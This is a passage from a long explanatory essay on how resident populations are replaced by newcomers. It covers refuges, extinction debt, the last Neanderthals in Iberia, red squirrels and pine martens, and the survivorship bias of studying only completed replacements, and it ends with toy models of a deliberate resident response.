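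But someone has to discover the practice first, and a shrinking population has fewer people who might. If each person has a one in 100,000 chance of discovering it in any year, 10,000 people whose numbers fall by 1 per cent a year will discover it about ten times before they die out. If their numbers fall by 10 per cent a year, they will discover it about once. These totals are the same as for mutations, with years in place of generations. A group can avoid the wait by copying the newcomers, as the tribes that bought muskets did, but a small group may still have too few people to keep up a difficult skill or defend its land.

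A successful response may stop the extra deaths within a year, but the population can take much longer to recover. If it falls from 10,000 to 1,000 and then grows by 2 per cent a year, it needs about 115 years to return to its former size.

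## Whether refuges preserve a population or only delay its loss

Residents who can neither copy the newcomers nor adapt in time may still survive in a refuge. The constant-advantage equation leaves refuges out because it uses a single value of s for the whole territory. That value is an average, and it can be positive even if residents do better than newcomers on half the land.

### An average that hides half the territory

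Suppose equal numbers of people live in the hills and the lowlands, and newcomers start at 1 per cent in both. They have an advantage of 0.10 per generation in the lowlands and a disadvantage of 0.05 in the hills. Their average advantage is 0.025, and with that value in the constant-advantage equation they go from 1 to 99 per cent in about 368 generations. But if nobody moves between the two places, newcomers reach 99 per cent in the lowlands in about 92 generations and disappear from the hills, so their overall share levels off at 50 per cent.

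Counting everyone in the territory together would be even more misleading than averaging the two rates. After 25 generations, newcomers make up nearly 6 per cent of the total, and almost all of them live in the lowlands, where they grow fastest. The log-odds of their overall share are then rising by about 0.09 per generation. A projection at that rate would have them reach 99 per cent in another 82 generations.

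Movement between the hills and the lowlands changes the outcome. Let p_L and p_H be the newcomers' shares in the lowlands and the hills, and let a fraction m of the people in each place, residents and newcomers alike, move to the other each generation:

dp_L/dt = 0.10 · p_L(1 − p_L) + m(p_H − p_L)

dp_H/dt = −0.05 · p_H(1 − p_H) + m(p_L − p_H)

The table gives the residents' shares once they stop changing.

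| People who move each generation | Residents' share in the hills | Residents' share in the lowlands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 82% | 8% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% | 37% | 13% |
| 8% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% or more | 0% | 0% |

A little movement keeps some residents in the lowlands, because more keep arriving from the hills. But movement also takes residents out of the hills and brings newcomers in. Once 10 per cent of people move each generation, the residents disappear from both places, although they still have the advantage in the hills.

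Amarasekare and Nisbet derived this threshold from a two-patch version of the Lotka–Volterra equations in *Spatial Heterogeneity, Source-Sink Dynamics, and the Local Coexistence of Competing Species* (2001). If a small resident population would grow at a rate a in the refuge and shrink at a rate b elsewhere, it can recover only if the rate of movement is below ab/(b − a). Here the threshold is 0.05 × 0.10/0.05, or 0.10. If a is at least as large as b, the population can recover at any rate of movement. A barrier that keeps newcomers out of the hills altogether also helps by raising a to the growth rate of a population with no competitors.

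A refuge can take a long time to fail. If 20 per cent of people move each generation, a small resident population shrinks by only about 1.1 per cent a generation and halves every 61 generations, or about every 1,500 years. The people living there might never notice the decline.

### Surviving by reaching empty land first

A weaker competitor can persist without any place of its own if it is better at reaching vacant land. The ecologist David Tilman used this idea in *Competition and Biodiversity in Spatially Structured Habitats* (1994) to explain why the dominant prairie grasses in Minnesota had not excluded other plants. *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage*, a chapter of an online ecology textbook, sets out the version for two species. The stronger competitor holds a share p₁ of all sites and the weaker one a share p₂:

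dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − μp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − μp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the rates at which the stronger and weaker species colonise sites, and μ is the rate at which occupants die. The stronger species takes any site it reaches, immediately displacing the weaker one if it is there. The weaker species can settle only on empty sites. But the stronger species never fills every site, because its members keep dying and take time to replace. Its share of sites levels off at 1 − μ/c₁, and the weaker species survives if c₂/c₁ is greater than c₁/μ. If c₁ is 0.05 a year and μ is 0.04, the stronger species holds 20 per cent of the sites, and the weaker one survives if it colonises more than 25 per cent faster than the stronger one.

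In the model that Tilman, May and colleagues (1994) presented in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, the strongest competitor dies out first when habitat is destroyed. It is also the slowest coloniser, so it suffers most when many of the sites its offspring reach no longer exist. The paper calls the delayed losses a debt because they occur generations after the damage. If the destroyed sites are scattered at random, the species' extinction becomes certain once the fraction destroyed equals the fraction it used to hold. In the paper's example, destroying a quarter of the sites is enough. The species would still hold about 8 per cent of the original sites after a century and 2 per cent after four centuries, so surveyors could easily find it common long after its extinction had become certain.

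Loehle points out in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited* that the arrangement of the damage matters as much as its extent. If 900 sites in a grid of 10,000 are destroyed at random, the surviving plants lose 9 per cent of their reproduction. If the 900 sites form a single block, only the plants along its edge lose offspring to it, and the average loss is 0.66 per cent. One large refuge is therefore safer than the same area split into small pieces. Repeated random disturbance, such as slash-and-burn farming, is worse than either pattern of destruction because it raises the death rate everywhere. In the example above, raising that rate by 0.01 a year would eliminate the stronger species.

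These equations were designed for plants, and they assume that a stronger competitor takes a site as soon as it arrives. People who defend their land can hold it longer. But the idea of an extinction debt applies to them too, because a people that can defend its land may still decline if it can no longer resettle the places it loses.

### The last Neanderthals in Iberia

The archaeologist João Zilhão has long argued that Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia after modern humans had settled the north, with the Ebro valley as the frontier. In *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested whether Neanderthals in such refuges could have survived the severe climate. They used 99 archaeological sites and simulated climates to estimate how many people each part of the peninsula could support. They then simulated the Neanderthal population between 50,000 and 38,000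 years ago, running each of three scenarios 1,000 times.

| Scenario | Maximum density per 100 km² | Maximum growth per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 people | 5% | About 2,000 to 3,000 people; survives both cold episodes |
| Moderate | 2 people | 2% | About 500 to 1,500 people; survives both cold episodes |
| Low | 1 person | 1% | About 100 people in coastal refuges; dies out in 10% of runs |

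During the two cold episodes, Heinrich events 5 and 4, melting icebergs chilled the North Atlantic. These episodes greatly reduced Neanderthal numbers but caused extinction only in the low scenario, where the population was already fragile. Even in that scenario, some coasts stayed habitable enough to support a small population for thousands of years, but numbers fell below 50 in 60 per cent of the runs. The model accounts for the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population but not for inbreeding, so it may understate the risk to such small populations.

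Shao and colleagues conclude that Neanderthal numbers were already declining before modern humans arrived, and that the truth lies between the moderate and low scenarios. Part of their reasoning is that a larger population would have survived, which is circular because the small population is supposed to explain the extinction. The high scenario matched the distribution of archaeological sites best. When they added modern humans to the moderate scenario, about 600 Neanderthals remained during the last cold phase, which also nearly halved the number of modern humans. The model therefore makes cold alone a less likely cause, but it does not show what made the Neanderthals fragile.

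How long the real refuges lasted is also uncertain. Most of the roughly 100 Iberian sites with tools of the kind associated with Neanderthals suggest that Neanderthals had left before 45,000 years ago. About a dozen sites are probably younger than 42,000 years, but Shao and colleagues say that these dates still need confirmation. Human remains from Sima de las Palomas, in the southeast, have been dated to about 42,000 and 38,400 years ago, but other researchers question these dates. The evidence for survival past 42,000 years ago therefore comes from a few sites, and the dates that would extend it past 39,000 years ago are disputed.

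The date modern humans reached the south is also disputed. Excavators at Lapa do Picareiro in Portugal reported that modern humans arrived there between 41,100 and 38,100 years ago. But the site has yielded fewer than 50 stone tools of the relevant kind, and the early dates come from below the layer containing them or from its lower edge. If the excavators are right, the Ebro valley was not much of a barrier.

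### Good hunting and habitable land

A refuge needs food as well as distance from competitors. In *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity*, Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023) divided Europe into 16 regions and estimated how many plant-eating animals each could support. In four regions, Neanderthal tools disappeared before modern human ones appeared. On average, these regions could support 49 per cent less small game and 41 per cent less medium-sized game than the others, and their plant growth was lower and less stable. Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for longer where small and medium-sized game was more plentiful.

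Mediterranean Iberia could support the most medium-sized game, almost four times as much by weight as Britain. Neanderthal tools also lasted longest there, until about 36,700 years ago by the study's estimate. But the full range of that estimate, about 32,200 to 38,000 years ago, is more recent than the youngest date Roberts and Bricher accept for any Neanderthal site in Europe.

Modern humans also tended to settle earlier in the regions with plentiful game, so these regions were not refuges from them. Their earlier arrival lengthens the overlap even if Neanderthals there disappeared no later than elsewhere. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues suggest that abundant food may have slowed the replacement by reducing competition, but they stress that a correlation does not establish the cause. Two groups could also occupy the same region for thousands of years without living in the same valley.

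The amount of habitable land does not explain the Neanderthals' decline. In *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP and Neanderthal territorial habitability*, Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025) used 123 fossil sites to map the conditions Neanderthals favoured. Highly suitable land rose from 2.2 per cent of the study area about 90,000 years ago to between 3.1 and 3.5 per cent in later periods. But only 0.9 per cent remained highly suitable throughout, so Neanderthals would often have had to move to stay in the best places.

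At the end of the study period, 50,000 years ago, Iberia and the Balkans became less suitable while much of central Europe remained suitable. Degioanni and colleagues suggest that some groups may have become trapped in the south, unable to reach better land or exchange mates with other groups. But modern humans had not yet spread across Europe by then, so the study cannot show whether this happened in the last refuges.

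A warmer climate could also have ended a refuge by making it attractive to modern humans. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (Sánchez Goñi, 2020) describes the view that forests spread through Iberia about 38,000 years ago and brought modern humans and Neanderthals into competition for the same niches. If dry conditions had kept the two groups apart until then, the change in climate removed that barrier. Like Banks and colleagues' account, this explanation depends on the disputed late sites.

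### Red squirrels, grey squirrels and pine martens

In Britain and Ireland, some refuges for native red squirrels have succeeded and others have failed. Landowners released North American grey squirrels in England from 1876 and in Ireland in 1911. In its 2018 review of British mammals, the Mammal Society estimated 2.7 million greys and 287,000 reds, with most of the reds in Scotland.

Grey squirrels have their largest advantage over red squirrels in broadleaved woodland, partly because they digest acorns better. They can also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but usually kills reds. Rushton and colleagues calculated in *Disease threats posed by alien species* (2006) that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where the virus was present. A single average replacement rate would therefore not fit either infected or uninfected areas.

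Conifer forests favour red squirrels over greys, especially large plantations of Sitka spruce such as Kielder in northern England. Reds can live on the small seeds at low densities, but the seeds provide too little food to support many greys. This refuge depends on how the forests are managed. If managers plant oak or other large-seeded trees among the conifers, or if a strip of broadleaved woodland leads into the forest, greys can live where they previously could not.

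The return of the pine marten, a native predator, has also changed the competition between red and grey squirrels in broadleaved woods. Gamekeepers and trappers had eliminated martens from most of Britain and Ireland by the early twentieth century, before greys spread widely. Martens have recovered since gaining legal protection. In *Population crash in an invasive species following the recovery of a native predator* (2014), Sheehy and Lawton reported that greys had become rare across about 9,000 square kilometres of the Irish midlands, and that reds had returned. In *The enemy of my enemy is my friend* (2018), Sheehy and colleagues found a similar pattern in Scotland, where greys were less likely to live in places that martens used heavily and reds were more likely to.

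Martens eat both species, but red squirrels evolved alongside them. In a 2020 experiment by Twining and colleagues, reds avoided feeders that smelled of marten and became more watchful, while grey squirrels did not respond. That result makes a causal explanation more convincing than the surveys alone would. Greys may now have refuges of their own, because martens tend to avoid towns. Twining and colleagues warned in 2021 that greys could persist in urban areas and might spread from there again if marten numbers fell.

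A refuge that only delays a loss can still save a population if the competitive advantage changes in the meantime. For red squirrels to recover in the Irish midlands, some had to survive nearby until pine martens returned, but no refuge had to last forever.

### The hills of Southeast Asia

The political scientist James C. Scott argues in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that people used the uplands of Southeast Asia as a refuge from states for some 2,000 years. The region stretches from Vietnam's central highlands to northeastern India and includes much of southwestern China. Lowland kingdoms needed people to grow rice, pay taxes and fight. Steep ground made the hills slow and expensive for their armies and tax collectors to reach. Scott argues that many hill peoples descend from lowlanders who fled, and that they chose ways of life that made them hard to control, such as moving their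 fields often and growing root crops that they could leave hidden in the ground.

The historian Victor Lieberman, in *A Zone of Refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), doubts that flight from states explains so much about upland life. Shifting cultivation also suits steep, thinly populated land, and people may have moved to the hills for other reasons. In *Slow Anthropology* (2014), the anthropologist Hjorleifur Jonsson objects that hill peoples often sought alliances and trade with lowland rulers. These critics are right that a way of life suited to fugitives is weak evidence that people had fled, particularly where no written records survive. But this dispute is mainly about why people lived in the hills, and many upland communities did stay largely beyond lowland control for centuries, whatever their reasons for being there.

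The barrier was the difficulty of crossing rough ground, and newcomers eventually reduced it. In the eighteenth century, maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas allowed Chinese settlers to farm slopes where rice would not grow. Conflicts over land with the Miao of Hunan and Guizhou led to a major uprising in 1795. Some Hmong, a related people, moved south into Vietnam and Laos in the nineteenth century. Scott says his argument does not apply after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones brought the hills within reach of governments. In Vietnam's central highlands, lowland settlers have since made the indigenous peoples a minority.

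These peoples have lost land and autonomy, but they still number in the tens of millions. The terrain preserved their independence only while lowlanders found the hills hard to enter or not worth the effort. Difficult terrain also helped the Mapuche, but they had an army and, later, cavalry to defend it.

### What makes a refuge last

A larger refuge is less likely to lose its people by chance, and connections between refuges allow people to resettle a place after its inhabitants die out. If four isolated refuges each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their residents in any thousand years, the chance that at least one still has residents is 82 per cent after 10,000 years but only 2 per cent after 50,000. If survivors always resettle an empty refuge before the next thousand years begin, the chance after 50,000 years rises to about 99.5 per cent. These figures assume that the refuges fail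 independently. The risk of losing all four would be much higher if a cold episode or an epidemic struck them all at once.

Connections with land that the newcomers hold make a refuge less likely to preserve its population, because residents leave and competitors come in. A population is most likely to last in several large refuges whose residents can reach one another more easily than the newcomers can reach them. The coasts of Iberia may have lacked such refuges, since even habitable stretches of shore could support few people and had little contact with one another.

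Even a large, connected refuge only delays a population's loss if newcomers have the advantage once they enter. It lasts until they find a way in, as lowlanders did in the Asian hills. Residents are much better protected when they have the local advantage, because they can recover after an incursion as long as too many of them don't leave. They can still lose that advantage if the newcomers learn to use the land or somebody changes it, so the red squirrels of Kielder depend on what foresters plant next.

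## The bias from studying only completed replacements

Many researchers have modelled the replacement of the Neanderthals, partly because it is complete, unlike the competition between red and grey squirrels in Britain. But even if newcomers replace a population by luck, their rise can look like the result of an advantage, because failed attempts are missing from the record.

### How luck can look like an advantage

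Suppose newcomers hold a share p of the N places for bands in a region, and neither side has an advantage. In the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of chance in population genetics, each place in the next generation goes to a copy of a band drawn at random from the current one. The newcomers' next share, p′, equals p on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/N.

Now discard every history in which the newcomers eventually disappear. A neutral population's chance of taking over equals its current share, so histories that move to p′ end in a takeover p′/p times as often as the average history. Weighting each possible p′ by that ratio gives

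E(p′ | takeover) = E(p′²)/p = [p² + p(1 − p)/N]/p = p + (1 − p)/N

The newcomers' share therefore rises by (1 − p)/N a generation on average. In the constant-advantage equation it rises by s · p(1 − p), and the two are equal when

s = 1/(Np)

When newcomers make up 10 per cent of 100 bands, studying only completed replacements makes them appear to have an advantage of 0.1, although their true advantage is zero. Across all histories, their average share stays at 10 per cent because the nine in ten histories in which they disappear offset their gains in the rest.

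Shafiey and Waxman published an exact version in 2017. In their equation (quoted by senecio7 in *Wright-Fisher model*, 2018), one place in each generation is reserved for the newcomers and the rest are filled at random, so the newcomers can never die out. If bands die one at a time, N/2 deaths correspond to about one Wright–Fisher generation, according to LibreTexts' *Random Genetic Drift*. With N = 100, the apparent advantage of 0.1 then applies to every 50 band deaths.

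A takeover that happens by chance can look about as fast as one driven by an advantage. A single neutral band that fills all 100 places takes about 200 generations on average, close to the 184 that newcomers with a constant advantage of 0.05 take to go from 1 to 99 per cent. In the neutral case, the newcomers' apparent advantage shrinks as they spread, from 0.1 when they hold 10 per cent of places to 0.02 when they hold half. But an archaeologist who noticed this might attribute it to residents starting to copy the newcomers.

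Schraiber, Griffiths and Evans (2013), in *Analysis and rejection sampling of Wright-Fisher diffusion bridges*, give the general rule for conditioning on an outcome. When the newcomers have a true advantage s, their apparent advantage in successful takeovers is

s · (1 + e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Nsp))

Changing the sign of s leaves this unchanged. Newcomers who win despite a disadvantage therefore rise in the same way as newcomers who win because of an equally large advantage. Schraiber and colleagues credit this result to Maruyama's 1974 work. The table shows it for 100 bands.

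| True advantage | Apparent advantage at 10% | Apparent advantage at 50% | Chance of takeover from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.108 | 0.051 | 63% |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 10% |
| −0.05 | 0.108 | 0.051 | 0.008% |

The first and last rows differ only in how often the newcomers win, which nobody can work out from the wins alone. The problem is much smaller in large populations. With 10,000 bands and newcomers at 10 per cent, chance produces an apparent advantage of only 0.001.

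Valleriani (2016), in *A conditional likelihood is required to estimate the selection coefficient in ancient DNA*, showed that the usual estimate can be badly wrong. In one test, he simulated populations of 54 in which one type was twice as fit as the other and each began with 27 members. He generated only histories in which the weaker type took over, although such a takeover would normally happen about once in 134 million attempts. The usual method, which finds the advantage that makes the observed steps most likely, gave the weaker type the higher fitness. When Valleriani also accounted for the known outcome, his estimate was close to the truth. But he knew the correct model, the population size and the exact count in every generation, none of which archaeologists know.

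The bias can also hide an advantage. When Valleriani kept only histories that ended with both types still present, the usual method showed almost no difference between them. A study limited to peoples who survived in refuges could miss an advantage for the same reason.

Kolodny and Feldman use this reasoning to defend their neutral migration model against the objection that modern humans' spread looks too steady to be due to chance. They plot nine randomly chosen runs with 500 bands in Europe, and many of them climb steadily, especially towards the end. Every run with one-way migration ends in replacement, so the selection of successes happens within each run, where the final climb begins after hundreds of other bands have settled and died out. When newcomers hold 10 per cent of the 500 places, their apparent advantage is 0.02, and continuing migration adds only about a twentieth as much.

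In some of these runs, modern humans reach a substantial share early on and then fall back. Such a reversal would be extremely unlikely if modern humans had a strong advantage, so Kolodny and Feldman suggest looking for one in the archaeological record.

### Newcomers who disappeared

The best candidate for a reversal is in the Levant. A modern human jawbone from Misliya Cave in Israel is between 177,000 and 194,000 years old, and modern humans buried their dead at Skhul and Qafzeh between about 120,000 and 90,000 years ago. Yet the known remains from around 60,000 years ago, at Kebara and Amud, are Neanderthal. Modern humans may have occupied much of the Levant and then lost it to Neanderthals, although a colder climate could have driven them out without any competition between the two groups.

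Genetic evidence suggests that these early groups were not the main ancestors of people now living outside Africa. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) found in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* that all non-Africans sequenced so far share Neanderthal ancestry from one episode of interbreeding 45,000 to 49,000 years ago, so their ancestors must still have formed a single population then. Modern human remains outside Africa from before about 50,000 years ago therefore belong to other populations. Kolodny and Feldman cite evidence that some of those people did leave a genetic trace, in modern human DNA that entered a Neanderthal population roughly 100,000 years ago.

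Even some descendants of that single population disappeared. Sümer and colleagues sequenced six people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany. Two of them were fifth- or sixth-degree relatives of a woman from Zlatý kůň, a site about 230 kilometres away in Czechia. The group numbered only a few hundred breeding adults and left no detectable ancestry in later peoples. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* had already reported the same for the Zlatý kůň woman, based on a less complete genome. A later study reported a trace of her ancestry in two people from Crimea, but Sümer and colleagues could not reproduce that result with better data.

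Six sites have yielded genome-wide data from modern humans more than 40,000 years old. They represent five populations, because the people at Ranis and Zlatý kůň belonged to the same one. Only the population at Tianyuan in China was clearly among the ancestors of later people. The other four contributed little or nothing, which counts against the idea that modern humans were bound to succeed wherever they spread.

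However, the failure of a small group is only weak evidence that it had no advantage. Among 100 bands, newcomers who hold 5 per cent of the places die out 95 per cent of the time with no advantage and 61 per cent of the time with an advantage of 0.05. If they hold 30 per cent, they die out 70 per cent of the time without the advantage and 5 per cent of the time with it. Dying out from that position is about 14 times as likely without the advantage, so it would be much stronger evidence against one. Nothing suggests that the Ranis group ever held such a large share of Europe, so the uncertain case of the Levant matters more.

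The success rate also depends on whether we count groups or species. Later modern humans replaced the Ranis people, who were also modern humans, so the disappearance was a failure for that group but not for the species. Counting outcomes by species therefore combines many such failures into a single success.

The Norse settlement of Vinland is a recorded example of a failed expansion. Kuitems, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for European presence in the Americas in AD 1021*, showed that someone at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland cut wood with metal blades in 1021. The buildings could hold perhaps 90 people, and the Norse did not stay long. According to *Erik the Red's Saga*, they thought the land was good but expected constant attacks from the people who already lived there. Iron weapons could not make up for such small numbers so far from home. Europeans who returned five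 centuries later had firearms, carried epidemic diseases and could send many more settlers. A model fitted only to the later colonies would make European expansion look more certain than it was.

### How often introduced species succeed

Biologists have tried to count failures among introduced species. The "tens rule" of the 1990s held that about a tenth of the species people brought into Britain established lasting populations and that a tenth of those, or about one in a hundred overall, became pests. The National Academies likewise estimated that about 10 per cent of introduced insect species establish lasting populations.

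Later data often gave higher figures than the tens rule. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a worldwide set of 1,466 bird introductions, of which 744 failed, so 49 per cent succeeded. For the second step, NE CASC (2024), a US climate research centre, describes a study by Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley of more than 12,000 plant species. On average, 17 per cent of established species caused harm at the country level and 25 per cent at the continent level. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, had already placed the tens rule among the less supported of six leading invasion hypotheses.

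Some of these higher rates may be too high. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out that in most cases nobody knows about the introductions that failed. People remember successes, such as the five muskrats that escaped near Prague in 1905, whose descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades. If five muskrats released elsewhere had died that winter, there might be no record of it.

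A species that is harmless now may also still be spreading. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports that 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species are invasive. That is 10.4 per cent of all introduced plants, including those that have not established, and far more than the one in a hundred that the rule implies. Researchers expect another 5,907 to become weeds, which would raise the share to 33 per cent. The rule's figures may be low partly because many species had arrived too recently to spread.

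The same problem would affect a historian who collected cases of replacement. Suppose newcomers enter 100 valleys. The historian knows of 20 finished contests, and the newcomers won 18 of them. In another 30 valleys the newcomers died out and left no record, and in the remaining 50 both populations are still present.

| Contests included | Newcomers' wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known finished contests | 18 of 20 | 90% |
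| All finished contests | 18 of 50 | 36% |
| All contests, including unfinished ones | 18 to 68 of 100 | 18 to 68% |

Counting the unfinished contests as failures would be as wrong as leaving them out. Slow contests are also more likely to be unfinished, so a sample of completed replacements makes replacement look faster than it is. If half of all replacements take 1,000 years and half take 5,000, only the fast ones that began 2,000 years ago have finished. The average duration of those completed replacements is 1,000 years, but the true average is 3,000. Such a sample would also exclude the Māori, whose population recovered after officials had confidently forecast their extinction.

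### Whether repeated success shows an advantage

Those who think modern humans had an advantage can cite Shultz and colleagues, who point out that three wins over archaic populations would be fairly unlikely if each contest were even. The small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, which disappeared about 50,000 years ago, might be a fourth case, but nobody has shown that it met modern humans.

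A neutral contest can still favour the larger population. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, if modern humans were twice as numerous as each rival and migration ran both ways, they would win each contest about 80 per cent of the time and all three about half the time. Repeated success is good evidence that something favoured modern humans, but the advantage could have been larger numbers rather than greater ability.

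The archaic populations may also have shared a weakness. Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* describes research from March 2026 on Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. About 65,000 years ago, a single lineage from southwestern France replaced all the others in Europe. The senior researcher, Cosimo Posth, thinks northern groups died in the cold and the survivors then spread into their land. If so, the survivors may have owed their success to where they lived. Their descendants had very little genetic diversity by about 42,000 years ago.

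A better defence is that the early failures came before modern humans had acquired their advantage. The Levantine groups and the Norse in Newfoundland would then be weak evidence about the people who succeeded later. But in a single region, failures will always come before the success, because a successful replacement leaves no residents for later newcomers to replace. We would see this order even if the newcomers' chances had never changed.

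The order becomes informative when newcomers take over several regions at about the same time. Suppose that newcomers have a constant one-in-ten chance of taking over each of three separate regions in any 10,000 years. All three takeovers would fall in the same 10,000 years about 0.4 per cent of the time. The genomes suggest a common timing, since Sümer and colleagues infer that interbreeding with the Denisovans also happened after the population of 45,000 to 49,000 years ago had formed. But that means one expanding population met both the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, so these were not independent trials. The evidence points to a change in that population or its circumstances, perhaps a new skill, faster growth or a better climate.

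Archaeologists who attribute the replacement to a new skill can point out that population densities in many parts of Europe rose between two- and tenfold around the time of the replacement or in the 10,000 years after it. People also settled places that had been empty, and their tools and art became more elaborate. Kolodny and Feldman think that migration and contact between the two groups may have caused these changes. They note that the tools of Neanderthals and modern humans in the Levant were indistinguishable shortly before the replacement, and that the full set of new practices reached Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later. This weakens the case that the full set explains modern humans' success, though one useful practice could have appeared earlier and left little trace.

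### A sample that includes the failures

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to select cases by how they began, whatever the outcome. They would define what counts as an arrival, such as newcomer DNA or tools appearing in a region where residents still lived, and list every arrival in a fixed period. For each one, they would estimate the size of both populations and how many more newcomers followed, and record whether either population had disappeared by a set date.

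*The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* applies a similar rule to 232 introduced mammal species. At each stage, it compares successes with failures only among species that completed the previous stage. Archaeologists could likewise ask which arriving groups settled, and then which of those spread.

| Explanation | What a complete sample should show |
|---|---|
| Lasting advantage | Newcomers win more often than their starting share predicts, even without reinforcements |
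| Chance | Newcomers win about as often as their starting share predicts |
| Migration | Success depends on the number of arrivals and falls when they stop |
| Advantage acquired later | Success per attempt rises after a certain date in several regions |

A small sample might be enough to detect an advantage. In the model with 100 bands, newcomers who start at 10 per cent have a 63 per cent chance of taking over with an advantage of 0.05 and a 10 per cent chance without one. In ten comparable contests, their chance of winning at least four would be about 97 per cent with the advantage and about 1 per cent without it.

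Finding ten comparable contests between kinds of human is probably impossible, and failed groups are the hardest to find. They occupied few sites for short periods, and archaeologists may have mistaken their tools for those of Neanderthals. For example, researchers were unsure who made the style of tools found at Ranis until they recovered modern human DNA from bones found with the tools. A fair sample would therefore require an estimate of how many such groups archaeologists have missed.

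Deliberate releases of animals come closer to a complete sample, because people choose when and where they happen. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* cites a 61 per cent establishment rate for organisms released to control weeds, and attributes it partly to the large numbers released. Biologists would have to vary the number released at comparable sites and record every failure to tell whether the organisms established themselves because they competed well or because so many were released.

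## What recognition and a deliberate response change

Biologists' records of removing introduced species show what can happen when people recognise a replacement and try to stop it. The constant-advantage equation cannot represent such an effort because its residents are passive.

Recognition means that the residents, or people acting for them, understand that the newcomers may replace them. Delay is the time that then passes before anyone responds effectively. Some of this delay may come from a collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A successful response also benefits those who did nothing, so each group has a reason to leave the work to others.

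### A response that weakens as residents lose ground

One added term is enough to represent a response. The model below is illustrative arithmetic with invented values, and does not come from a published study:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[s − k(1 − p)]

As before, p is the newcomers' share and s is their advantage. The residents' response has strength k when they make up almost the whole population. It weakens in proportion to their share, 1 − p, because people who have lost land and neighbours have less to fight with.

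The expression in square brackets is the newcomers' remaining advantage. It is negative when their share, p, is below 1 − s/k, so they decline when they start below that share and grow when they start above it. With s = 0.05 and k = 0.1, this tipping point is 50 per cent. If k is smaller than s, the response can slow the newcomers' growth but never reverse it.

Suppose that residents recognise the threat when newcomers make up 10 per cent of the population. If the residents wait 40 generations to respond, the newcomers reach 45 per cent. The response still works, but it is so weak at first that bringing the newcomers back to 10 per cent takes about 104 generations. If the residents wait 80 generations, the newcomers reach 86 per cent and the response fails. The newcomers then take 63 generations to reach 99 per cent, instead of 56 with no response.

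The residents' deadline in this example is about 44 generations after recognition. Doubling the strength of the response moves the tipping point to 75 per cent and gives them another 22 generations. Recognising the threat at 1 per cent instead of 10 gives them another 48, but few people would notice the newcomers' slow gains at that stage.

A larger advantage is easier to notice but leaves less time to respond. If newcomers had the same advantage as European settlers in New Zealand in the 1840s and 1850s, and the residents' response was twice as strong as that advantage, residents would have only 11 years to act after the newcomers reached 10 per cent of the population.

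### When newcomers keep arriving

Immigration adds a further term, m(1 − p). In each generation, newcomers from outside take a fraction m of all places, and residents held 1 − p of those places. The shares stop changing when

kp² − (k − s)p + m = 0

This has a solution only if m is at most (k − s)²/4k. In the example, that limit is 0.00625, or one place in 160 each generation. Above that rate, the response cannot contain the newcomers even if it begins at once. If m is 0.001, an early response holds them at about 2 per cent.

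Even this low rate of immigration shortens the deadline from about 44 generations to 39. The residents who narrowly succeeded after waiting 40 generations would now narrowly fail, because the newcomers would have reached almost 50 per cent and the tipping point would have fallen to 48 per cent.

### Comparing the assumptions

The table starts with newcomers at 10 per cent and an advantage of 0.05, then changes the assumptions of the constant-advantage equation.

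| Change to the equation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Newcomers reach 99 per cent in 136 generations |
| Residents halve the advantage every 50 generations by copying | Newcomers stop at 80 per cent |
| A quarter of the population lives in a refuge that newcomers cannot enter | Newcomers stop at 75 per cent |
| An outside power lowers the newcomers' growth rate by 0.06 | Newcomers fall to 1 per cent in 240 generations |
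| Residents respond at once, with k = 0.1 | Newcomers fall to 1 per cent in 52 generations |
| Immigrants take one place in 100 each generation | Newcomers reach 99 per cent in 98 generations |
| Residents respond at once, but immigrants take one place in 100 | Newcomers reach 99 per cent in 221 generations |

For residents who can act, the most important assumption in this table is that they stay passive. Copying can at most remove the newcomers' advantage, but a deliberate response can turn it into a disadvantage. The next most important assumption is that the population is closed, because enough immigration defeats even an immediate response.

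This ranking depends partly on the values chosen. If k were 0.05 or less, the response would not reverse any replacement, and a secure refuge would matter more. A refuge can also support a response. If the people in the refuge make up more than s/k of the whole population and can help residents elsewhere, the newcomers never reach the tipping point.

The ranking also depends on how the response changes as the newcomers spread. In the next table, s is still 0.05 and the maximum strength of the response is still 0.1.

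| Response | Newcomers' remaining advantage | If it begins at 10 per cent | If it begins at 86 per cent | If it begins at 10 per cent and immigrants take one place in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens as residents lose share | s − k(1 − p) | Newcomers disappear | Residents disappear | Residents disappear |
| Stays constant | s − k | Newcomers disappear | Newcomers disappear | Newcomers settle at 20% |
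| Grows as newcomers spread | s − kp | Newcomers settle at 50% | Newcomers settle at 50% | Newcomers settle at 65% |
| Needs both alarm and strength | s − 4kp(1 − p) | Newcomers settle at 15% | Residents disappear | Newcomers settle at 30% |

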